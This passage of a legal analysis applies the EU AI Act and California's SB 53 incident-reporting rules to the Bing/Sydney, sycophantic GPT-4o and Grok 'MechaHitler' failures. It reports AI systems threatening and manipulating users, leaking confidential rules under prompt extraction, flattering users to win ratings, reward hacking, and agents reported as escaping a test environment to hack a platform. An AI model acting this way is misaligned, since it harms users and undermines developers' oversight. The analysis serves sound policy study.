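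A provider can try to rebut the presumption. OpenAI might have had an argument for GPT-4o in April 2025, since it had released stronger models by then and the standard rises as the most advanced models improve. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a model. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, so unless OpenAI had already won an exemption, it would have had to report any serious incident the update caused.

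Conversely, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The provider's duties then start when the Commission informs it of the decision. Designation would be a natural response to a scandal involving a smaller model, but it would come too late to require a report on the scandal itself.

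The EU and California also count compute somewhat differently. The Commission's guidelines include the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, even data it later discards. They exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. SB 53 mentions neither case. The difference could matter for a model near a threshold, though probably not for Grok 3.

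The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignored them would take a considerable risk.

### Whether Microsoft or OpenAI would have reported Bing

The EU duty falls on the provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider does this when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, whether paid or free, including through a chatbot on a website. OpenAI and xAI were clearly the providers of GPT-4o and Grok 3. Bing's provider is harder to identify because OpenAI developed the model and Microsoft built the chatbot.

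OpenAI is the more likely provider of the model. When a company builds a product with another developer's model, the Commission generally treats the developer as the provider of the model and the company as the provider of the system. This holds even if the developer supplied the model outside the EU, as OpenAI may well have done, because the model reaches the EU market with the product. The exception is when the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU. There is no sign that OpenAI did so, and Microsoft almost certainly had testers in the EU, since it had them in more than 169 countries.

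Microsoft's customization of the model for search could change the answer, but only if it was very extensive. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For GPT-4 that would be about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, close to what Epoch AI records for the whole training of Qwen-2.5 72B. If Microsoft neither knew nor could estimate the original figure, the cutoff would instead be a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Adapting GPT-4 to a search engine probably took far less than either amount. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present.

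A better argument for treating Microsoft as the provider rests on its branding. A company can be a provider if it has another company develop a model for it and then releases that model under its own name. Microsoft had its own "Prometheus" branding, and if OpenAI made a separate version of GPT-4 to Microsoft's order, Microsoft could arguably be the provider of that version. But Microsoft credited OpenAI with the underlying model, and OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name a month later. It therefore seems more likely that OpenAI gave Microsoft early access to its own product than that it developed a model on Microsoft's behalf.

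The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exception would probably not have applied to Bing. Microsoft or OpenAI might also have called it a test, and a limited preview has some features of one, but Microsoft was offering a commercial search product to the public.

So OpenAI would most likely have owed any EU report on Bing, while Microsoft held the records of the conversations. The Code of Practice only partly addresses this split. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must tell companies that use their models, and users of the resulting products, how to report incidents to them. Microsoft would then know how to report incidents to OpenAI, but Article 55 does not require it to do so.

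The question would have been simpler in California, because SB 53 gives the duty to report to the company that trained the model and has no concept of placing a model on the market. If GPT-4 had been large enough, OpenAI would have had to report. Microsoft would have had to report too only if it had done enough training of its own to become a frontier developer.

### Models released before August 2025

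The EU duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Those models include GPT-4, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025. If one of them failed in the same way in December 2026, its provider would have a good argument that it did not yet have to report.

Updates do not end the exemption, because the Commission regards a model as the same model from the start of its main training run onward, including any changes its provider makes after release. Another update like that of April 2025 would count as part of the old GPT-4o, even if OpenAI released it in early 2027. A model from a new main training run would not get the extra time.

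The transition would exclude all three episodes for a reason that has nothing to do with what happened, so the comparison here ignores it.

SB 53 has no similar grace period. Since January 2026, the duty has applied to any frontier model, whatever its release date. Grok 3 meets California's threshold, so the duty already covers it. The EU's threshold is much lower, but it may have no effect on Grok 3 until August 2027.

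### Signing the Code and failing to report

Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. Microsoft has also signed the Code, but Meta declined to.

Article 55's duty to report binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Signing mainly changes how a provider shows that it has complied. The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce their fines to reflect the commitments they have carried out. A provider that hasn't signed must explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. It also hasn't committed to the Code's deadlines.

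Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to monitor models after release, using methods such as user feedback and checks of social media (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Such monitoring might have helped with all three failures, which users were discussing publicly within days.

For the first year, the Commission treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. That leniency ended when the Commission's enforcement powers began, and the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

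The EU's maximum fines are much larger than California's. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million, regardless of the company's revenue.

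## California's four categories of critical safety incident

Suppose that the models behind Bing, ChatGPT and Grok had all been large enough for SB 53 to cover them. Their developers would still have had to report only a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code. (Writers sometimes cite section 1107 of the Labor Code instead, but that is where SB 53's whistleblower protections begin.) AGORA's copy of the enacted text lists four categories, which can be given short names:

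- Weight tampering: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materializes, and harm results.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

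On the public record, none of the three episodes fits any of these categories. Bing and Grok fall outside them mainly because there is no sign that either physically hurt anyone. GPT-4o is a harder case because nobody knows how many users the April 2025 update harmed. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, so the same analysis should largely apply there.

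### Weight tampering

SB 53 defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The system prompt is part of the input, so changing it can change every reply without changing the weights.

This category refers specifically to model weights, which rules out the Grok incidents. xAI's code change of 7 July 2025 added old instructions to the model's input and, by the company's account, did not touch the model. A deliberate change to the instructions would not qualify either. xAI blamed Grok's Holocaust denial in May 2025 on an "unauthorized modification", but it described a change to the prompt, which left the weights unaffected. Reading "model" broadly, to cover the whole chatbot, would not change the result, because the category would still be limited to weights.

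With GPT-4o, the weights did change, but OpenAI changed them itself. An authorized change is still authorized if it has effects that nobody wanted.

The bill's history strongly suggests that "unauthorized" applies to every item in the phrase "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights". If it applied only to access, any training update that led to an injury would be reportable, including OpenAI's. But in July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed an earlier version of the bill that had the same list and no requirement of injury. If "unauthorized" had applied only to access, that version would have required developers to report every routine training update.

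Marvin von Hagen got the Bing chatbot to reveal its confidential rules, but those were text in its instructions rather than model weights. There is no sign that anyone stole GPT-4's weights or altered them without permission.

### Catastrophic harm

A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses of over $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

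- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, according to the committee's September analysis, so a scandal that cut a developer's market value by $1 billion would not qualify.

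It is unclear how much harm must occur before a developer has to report. The category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". On a strict reading, a risk materializes only when the feared event happens, so there must be more than 50 victims or over $1 billion in damage. On a looser reading, any harm is enough if it came from a risk of that size. If someone used a model's expert help to release nerve gas in a crowded station, but the device mostly failed and three people died, only the looser reading would require a report.

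The strict reading fits the wording better. Arnold and Llerena adopt it, as does a set of proposed amendments on the same page as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, though these opinions are not really independent because both come from the same legal research institute. A Senate floor analysis from September 2025 also describes catastrophic risks as "events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The best argument for the looser reading is that the Legislature wanted authorities to learn promptly of "emerging risks", and a failed nerve gas attack is surely one. The law also states no minimum for "harm". Still, the strict reading seems more likely to prevail.

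The choice of reading does not change the result for the three episodes, because even the looser one requires a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage arising in one of the three listed ways.

Bing's messages came closest to describing a critical safety incident. It wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and it threatened to blackmail and hack Seth Lazar. But describing a plan to make a virus is far from giving expert-level help in making one, and Kevin Roose observed that the chatbot could write about hacking but had no way to do it. Bing arguably evaded its *user's* control when it kept declaring its love while Roose tried to change the subject, but that created no foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to dozens of people.

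Grok's threatening posts about a named user don't qualify either. In California, assault requires an attempt to injure someone and the present ability to do it, so a written threat is not enough. Incitement is not on the list, although antisemitic propaganda could conceivably contribute to mass violence.

Of the three, only GPT-4o could realistically have caused more than 50 serious injuries, given ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. The main obstacle is the type of conduct, not the number of victims. Flattering a user who is ill is not a cyberattack or help with a weapon, and California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder. Injuries spread across thousands of unconnected conversations might also not count as a "single incident", though one could argue that the update itself was the incident.

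### Loss of control

SB 53 does not define loss of control. The term could mean that the developer cannot stop or correct the model, or that the model acts toward a goal the developer did not intend, even if the developer can still switch it off. Most broadly, it could mean any unintended harmful behavior.

If the developer must be unable to stop the model, none of the episodes qualifies, because Microsoft capped the length of conversations, OpenAI restored the previous version in about a day, and xAI turned the bot off. The definition of catastrophic risk partly supports this reading, since it refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. But the Legislature used different words for the reporting category, so it may have meant something broader.

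The committee's analyses suggest that it did. Their discussion of loss of control begins with a boat-racing video game. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was developing a system that taught itself to play the game by trying to score points. The system learned to circle a harbor, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. It maximized the reward it had been given, which was not quite what its developer wanted, without escaping anyone's control.

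GPT-4o's failure looks much the same. OpenAI rewarded responses that users rated highly, and the model learned to flatter them. The committee mentions flattery and sycophancy by chatbots, but in a passage on propaganda and manipulation rather than under loss of control. A court might also give little weight to an illustration in a committee analysis. The April update therefore arguably involved a loss of control, but this is not obvious.

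Bing's case depends on how to interpret the behavior of Sydney, a persona that Microsoft did not intend the public to see. Sydney disclosed rules it was instructed to keep confidential, and it kept steering a conversation toward love against the user's wishes. That looks somewhat like a model pursuing its own aim. But Microsoft said the model became confused in long conversations, which sounds more like an ordinary malfunction.

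There seem to be reasonable arguments both for and against saying that xAI lost control of Grok. Grok was largely following instructions, and it seems odd to call a model out of control when it does what its developer's own code tells it to do. But a driver who presses the wrong pedal has lost control of the car, even though the car is responding correctly. xAI did not know which instructions Grok was receiving, and it did not stop the resulting output for about 16 hours. Some of Grok's Nazi references also went beyond anything users had requested.

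The broadest meaning would cover all three episodes, but also almost any harmful malfunction. It is probably too broad, because the Legislature could have written "malfunction" if it had wanted that.

For Bing and Grok, the argument about control doesn't affect the outcome, because the loss of control must also cause death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define "bodily injury", but it uses "serious injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere, so "bodily injury" presumably includes minor physical harm. Even so, it is hard to see how the phrase could cover a bad night's sleep, a false accusation or racist abuse. If someone had read Grok's threatening posts and injured the man they named, xAI would have had to consider whether Grok caused the injury.

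### Whether a suicide linked to GPT-4o would count

The category lists death separately, so a suicide would not have to qualify as a bodily injury. Injuries from a suicide attempt would probably count as bodily injury, and so would physical damage from an eating disorder that the chatbot had encouraged. Psychosis without physical injury is less certain, because nothing in the statute indicates whether a mental illness can be a bodily injury.

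The harm itself is therefore not the main difficulty. A report would probably still not be required, for two reasons.

OpenAI could deny that it had lost control of the model, because it had chosen the training, approved the release and could reverse the update. The boat-racing comparison is a decent reply, but only if "loss of control" covers a model that its developer can still switch off.

Causation is the other problem. The category covers a loss of control "causing" death or bodily injury, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. The Legislature evidently knew how to write a looser test but did not use it here. A loss of control could still qualify without being the only cause of the harm, but suicides usually have several causes, and OpenAI could argue that the chatbot was at most a contributing factor.

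The *loss of control*, here the change in behavior that the April update introduced, must also have caused the death. Showing that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to it would not be enough. Causation would be very difficult to show for a user who had talked to GPT-4o for months, since the model was also sycophantic outside the five days of the update.

In practice, the developer first decides whether an incident must be reported. A company that can plausibly dispute both loss of control and causation, and that may face a lawsuit over the same death, has little reason to treat a doubtful case as reportable.

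### Deception of the developer

Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm, which makes it relevant to failures that embarrassed companies without injuring anyone. A case qualifies only if it meets four conditions: the model used deceptive techniques against its developer, it did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, this happened outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

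Arnold and Llerena applied these elements to a much more serious event. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena thought each element was uncertain and the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest to establish. A Cal OES official later told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A chatbot's insults or flattery probably would not meet that threshold either.

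Bing falsely told a journalist that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams. The claim was about Microsoft's staff but was made to someone outside the company, and it did not disable any control. Grok told users on X that its "MechaHitler" posts were satire, but this did not hide the posts from xAI.

The GPT-4o episode did not demonstrate any greater risk of mass casualties, even if one accepts that the model deceived OpenAI. The argument for deception is based on user ratings, which were one of the ways OpenAI judged the model's responses. A model that flatters people into giving it high ratings makes those ratings less reliable, and one could call that subverting the developer's monitoring. But the flattery was aimed at users, and OpenAI missed the problem mainly because it was not testing for sycophancy.

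### How the categories became narrower

The bill's categories were broader in the summer of 2025 than in the enacted text. The committee's July analysis describes the version of 8 July, the day xAI took the Grok bot offline. Comparing that version with the enacted text shows whether later amendments excluded any of the three failures.

| Category | Version of 8 July 2025 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
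| Weight tampering | No harm required | Death or bodily injury required |
| Catastrophic harm | Risk to more than 100 people or over $1 billion, from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Risk to more than 50 people or over $1 billion, from a single incident |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | No showing of increased risk required | Materially increased catastrophic risk required |

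The bill became broader in one respect, as the number of victims required fell from more than 100 to more than 50. But a developer no longer has to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone gets hurt, which is a large change for anyone worried about espionage. The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns".

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had called the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk that could expose companies to investigation over what a model might do. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the bill's definitions "vague and contradictory" and argued that a developer could not feasibly report incidents in products that other companies controlled. Bing was such a product, since Microsoft ran the chatbot on a model that OpenAI had developed.

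The earlier wording probably would not have changed any of the results. It did not require injury for weight tampering or increased risk for deception, but the first still required an unauthorized act involving the weights, and the second a model that deceived its developer. "Course of conduct" fits an update that affects millions of separate conversations better than "single incident" does, but the July version also required a "dangerous capability", which covered abilities such as helping to build a weapon and not flattery.

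Grok would have come closest to a reportable incident under the old loss-of-control category. If someone had lost a job or a contract because of one of its false accusations, that person could have argued that Grok had damaged their rights in money or property. xAI would then have needed to show that it had not lost control of Grok. No such loss is known, however, and damage to someone's reputation is not obviously damage to property.

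At the July hearing, the committee also proposed a fifth category, which would have required developers to report when a model first reached one of their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk. The enacted law omits it. The category would have provided useful warnings about increasingly capable models, but as far as anyone has disclosed, none of the three failures involved a model newly reaching such a threshold.

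The three episodes fall outside SB 53 because the bill was aimed at a different kind of event even before the late amendments.

### Why the law is limited to catastrophic risk

The committee based the limit on the principle of marginal risk, which it took from Bommasani and colleagues. They recommended that policymakers focus on AI risks beyond those society already accepts from older technologies, such as search engines. The committee argued that the dangers on SB 53's list meet this test. For example, a search engine might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one. The July analysis added that the high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured".

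This is a good argument for concentrating on new risks, but it doesn't show that the law should cover only enormous ones. An older search engine could not spend an hour trying to persuade a user to leave his wife, or learn to agree with each user's delusions. These risks are new, and although they are small or uncertain for any one person, a company can expose hundreds of millions of people to them at once.

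The limit is easier to defend on practical grounds, because developers would probably disagree about when flattery becomes harmful. Bommasani and colleagues had themselves advised starting with a narrow list. The Legislature also found that the law should alert the public to "serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies.

Critics reply that the threshold is much too high for such a light duty. Arnold and Llerena point out that if developers report only mass casualties, the government will learn little that it doesn't already know. They also argue that a report should help officials work out whether an event involved deception or increased risk, so it makes little sense to require developers to establish this before reporting. LawAI similarly objects that a developer cannot judge with confidence whether deception demonstrates materially increased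 catastrophic risk.

These objections seem right, but they are mostly about warning signs of catastrophe, such as stolen weights or a model that escapes from a test. ARI, a US advocacy group, criticized SB 53 in November 2025 for lacking independent verification, minimum safety standards and any emergency response. It also focused on catastrophic risk and did not argue that the law should cover everyday harm from chatbots. A law that satisfied all these critics could still leave out the Bing, GPT-4o and Grok failures. The stronger case for including them comes from Bommasani and colleagues' emphasis on harms that nobody had anticipated.

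### The California result for each episode

The table treats all three models as frontier models, except in the last row.

| | Bing | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight tampering | No (clear): no known unauthorized access or change | No (clear): OpenAI authorized the change | No (clear): instructions changed, not weights |
| Catastrophic harm | No (clear): no risk on the required scale | No (clear): flattery is not a listed kind of conduct | No (clear): hateful posts are not a listed kind of conduct |
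| Loss of control | No: control arguable, but no documented death or bodily injury | Probably not: control and causation arguable; injuries unknown | No: control arguable, but no documented death or bodily injury |
| Deception | No (clear): no deception that subverted the developer's controls | No (clear): no increase in catastrophic risk | No (clear): no deception of xAI |
| Report required if the model is covered | No | Probably not | No |
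| Model large enough to be covered | Probably not | Probably not | Very likely |

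## How the EU definition of a serious incident applies to AI models

The EU requires much less harm than California does before a company has to report. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four outcomes:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
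- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU definition, a single death is enough for a serious incident, whatever kind of conduct led to it. If a chatbot's flattery leads to a suicide, that qualifies, whereas SB 53 would cover it only if the developer had also lost control of the model. But the EU definition has a drafting problem that California's doesn't.

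### A definition written for systems

The Act defines a serious incident only for AI *systems*, but Article 55(1)(c) applies the definition to providers of AI *models*. On the strictest literal reading, a model cannot have a serious incident, so its provider never has anything to report. A more sensible literal reading is that the provider must report when a system built on its model malfunctions and causes one of the four outcomes. This reading would be easy to apply to Bing, ChatGPT and Grok, which were all finished products. It is harder to apply to a model that does damage during testing, before anyone has built a product around it.

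EU lawyers consider more than literal meaning when they interpret a law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on another part of the Code, lists three common methods, which look at the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. The report also applies the principle of *effet utile*, under which a law should be read in a way that makes it effective. This principle weighs heavily against a reading that would leave the duty with no practical effect.

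The Commission adapts the definition in paragraph 103 of its guidelines on general-purpose models by replacing "system" with "model". A serious incident is then any incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model that leads to one of the four outcomes. The Commission also adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters, which are not in Article 3(49). It justifies the addition by pointing to providers' other duties under Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks and keep their models secure.

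The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission appears to apply the reporting duty to models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI failed to file a required report after models escaped a test environment in May 2026.

The Commission's substitution of "model" for "system" could help xAI, which blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions rather than on the model. If a serious incident must be an incident of the model, xAI could argue that only the surrounding system failed. It would not have that argument under the Act's original wording, because the Grok bot was plainly a system.

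The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) mostly closes this gap. Its test is whether the "involvement" of a company's model directly or indirectly led to the harm. Grok's model wrote the posts, so it was involved, even if the instructions were the cause. The chapter also requires companies to analyze the inputs that contributed to the harmful output, which in Grok's case would include the old instructions.

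### Whether manipulation counts as a serious incident

The legal researchers Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, set out a purposive reading of the duty that is broader than the guidelines' reading. Under it, a provider would also have to report a systemic risk that has materialized, such as harmful manipulation. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

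There is a reasonable case for this reading. The Commission has already added cybersecurity breaches to the definition because of a provider's other duties, which include assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The same reasoning could add manipulation. Signatories of the Code of Practice also accept that purposive interpretation is "particularly important", given how quickly AI is developing.

But the Code also says that the Act's definitions take precedence over any other interpretation. The Code's reporting deadlines cover the four outcomes and cybersecurity breaches, but not manipulation. Paragraph 103 also returns to the four outcomes after adding cybersecurity. A company facing a fine of up to 3% of its turnover could fairly object that nobody had told it to report anything else. The narrower reading therefore seems more likely to prevail, though the Court of Justice has not ruled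 on it.

Even the purposive reading may not cover the three chatbot failures. The Code of Practice describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at very large numbers of people or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Under the Code, the risk is particularly relevant in multi-turn conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

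On balance, GPT-4o's flattery doesn't fit the description well. It reached a large population and could reinforce a user's false beliefs over a long conversation, but it is harder to call it strategic. Training had taught the model to win approval, so it tended to agree with whatever each user already thought and did not push people toward any particular view. Many users also noticed the flattery and complained about it. One could reply that seeking approval is itself a strategy and that the users most at risk were the least likely to notice.

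Bing's conversation with Kevin Roose looks more like manipulation. Over many turns, the chatbot used what he had told it about his marriage to try to persuade him to leave his wife. But Roose was one person, and deciding whether to leave his wife did not make him a high-stakes decision-maker in the Code's sense. He also recognized what the chatbot was doing and stayed with his wife. Bing could have posed a systemic risk if it had done this to very many people, but there is no evidence that it did.

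If the purposive reading covers every systemic risk, other entries in the Code fit these failures better than manipulation does. Its examples of risks for companies to consider include harm to public mental health, which fits the GPT-4o failure, and hateful content, which fits Grok's. These count as systemic risks only if they are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much weaker chatbots can also flatter people or produce hate speech.

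Manipulation could also be reportable under the rights category, even without a purposive reading. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities among practices banned since February 2025. A breach of either ban would arguably infringe an obligation that protects fundamental rights. However, the ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely, and it covers subliminal and "purposefully" manipulative techniques. It is unclear whether "purposefully" can describe a tendency that a model acquired accidentally in training.

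### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, and it avoids the drafting problem because it applies to systems. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. The European Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets credit. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. ChatGPT might become part of one if a school used it to grade exams, but none of these three episodes involved anything like that.

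The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended *Article 113* of the AI Act delays them until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards meant to guide companies were late, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

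The postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Future of Life Institute still lists its starting date as 2 August 2026. Article 73 may therefore already be formally in force, but it would apply to few or no systems until the classification rules take effect.

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is useful because it interprets the definition that both duties share. It does not govern reports about general-purpose models, but the AI Office would need a good reason to interpret the same words differently for those models.

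### Which of the outcomes could apply

None of the three chatbots disrupted critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets a high threshold for irreversible disruption. Its examples include the permanent loss of essential records and damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure.

There was no known harm to property or the environment either. The draft guidance treats property damage as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and says the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. These tests are about damaged or destroyed property, so they don't seem to cover the reputation of someone Grok falsely accused. The guidance's examples of environmental harm include contamination and the disruption of ecosystems.

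Marvin von Hagen got Bing to reveal its confidential rules, which was the closest any of these failures came to a cybersecurity breach. The Code of Practice defines the exfiltration of model weights to include "associated assets" taken from secure storage, and a system prompt could conceivably be such an asset. But a prompt that users can extract with clever questions is not in secure storage, and its disclosure does little damage. The instructions that changed Grok's behavior came from xAI's own code update, and there was no sign of an intruder.

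This leaves health, where GPT-4o is the main candidate, and fundamental rights, where Grok is. The Bing episode is unlikely to qualify under either. One night of poor sleep is not serious harm to health, and Bing's threats to a few users fall far short of the large-scale interference with rights that the draft guidance requires. OpenAI, the likely provider of Bing's model, probably would not have had to report the episode in the EU.

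### What counts as causing harm

A serious incident requires an incident or malfunction as well as a qualifying outcome, and the first requirement is easy to meet. The European Commission's draft guidance describes a malfunction as a function "not performing as intended" and lists unexpected behavior as an example. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended, and Microsoft and xAI treated their chatbots' behavior as something to fix.

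Under the draft guidance, a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have occurred, in the form it took, without it. The malfunction need not be the only cause, and another person's decision can come between it and the harm. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan and indirectly harms the patient because a doctor relies on the reading and makes the wrong diagnosis.

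The same reasoning seems to apply when the user makes the decision. Suppose someone stops taking a necessary medicine because a chatbot praised the idea, and then becomes seriously ill. The chatbot has indirectly caused the illness if the person would otherwise have kept taking the medicine. This standard of indirect causation is easier to meet than SB 53's requirement that a loss of control be "causing" death or bodily injury.

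The result can still depend on how one describes the malfunction. If it was GPT-4o's April update, causation depends on whether the user would still have stopped the medicine after talking to the previous version, which was also somewhat sycophantic. If it was sycophancy in general, causation is much easier to show, because GPT-4o is compared with a model that would have questioned the decision. Article 3(49) doesn't limit a malfunction to a single update, so the broader description seems allowed.

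The draft guidance limits causation to cases where people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A company could invoke this limit when users deliberately provoke a chatbot, as some did with Bing and Grok. That argument seems weak for a chatbot released to the public, because people will predictably try to provoke it.

Under the Code of Practice, a company must also report when it isn't sure that its model led to the harm but "suspect[s] with reasonable likelihood" that it did. The Code doesn't set a probability for this. A company would probably have to report if a transcript showed its chatbot encouraging a user to do something dangerous shortly before the user did it. An anonymous claim on social media might not be enough.

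### Tracking incidents before reporting them

Tracking has to come first among the duties in Article 55(1)(c), because a company that never looks for injured users will seldom have grounds to suspect that its model hurt anyone. The Code of Practice explains that the relevant information is often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. Signatories therefore commit to setting up a process in advance. They must review sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and keep the records for at least five years.

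This would have mattered most for GPT-4o, since OpenAI did not say in its posts whether it had looked for injured users. Under the Code, the company would have needed a way to find them. It is less certain how thorough the search would have been, because the Code gives companies considerable discretion over their methods.

The Code also defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The April update fits that description well if nobody was seriously hurt. Signatories must consider near misses when they assess a model's risks, but they don't have to report them separately. They include patterns of near misses only in a report on a related serious incident. The AI Office might therefore have learned of the sycophancy problem from OpenAI only after a later version of the model had harmed someone.

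### The Commission's reporting template

The Commission's November 2025 template follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reported that the Commission said the template would promote "consistent and transparent reporting". The template is separate from the one for high-risk systems. Providers submit reports through EU SEND, a confidential online platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

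An initial report covers seven items, as act legal sets out:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done or plans to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns found by monitoring the model after release. This is considerably more than California requires. According to act legal, the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

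OpenAI's two public posts about GPT-4o contain much of the information the form requires, including the dates, the model, the company's response and a preliminary account of the cause. The main gap is the form's second item. A provider may state that it does not yet have some information, but it must then investigate the incident's effects and update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

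## Whether the GPT-4o update seriously harmed health

Harm to users' mental health is the most plausible reason OpenAI might have had to report the April 2025 GPT-4o update in the EU. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers serious harm to a person's health, "mental and/or physical", and a single case is enough. So OpenAI would have had to report the update if it had reason to suspect that the update had made a user seriously ill or led to a death.

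No such case is publicly known. There is more evidence that GPT-4o harmed people over the whole period it was available, starting in May 2024, but most of it is either lawsuit allegations or studies that cannot show causation.

### What counts as serious harm to health

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gives examples of serious harm to health, including a life-threatening illness, a condition that requires hospitalization, and a "serious psychological disease", meaning one that interferes with significant life activities such as day-to-day functioning. An evening of distress would not qualify, but a delusion that kept someone from working for several weeks probably would, and a condition that required inpatient psychiatric care clearly would.

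Although the draft guidance covers only high-risk systems, it seems reasonable to use these examples for GPT-4o, since the Code explicitly includes mental harm. But they are harder to apply to a chatbot because the Commission adapted them from guidance on medical devices, and doctors who use a device can often see whether it has hurt a patient. OpenAI can see a user's conversations, but it usually cannot tell whether the user later went to hospital.

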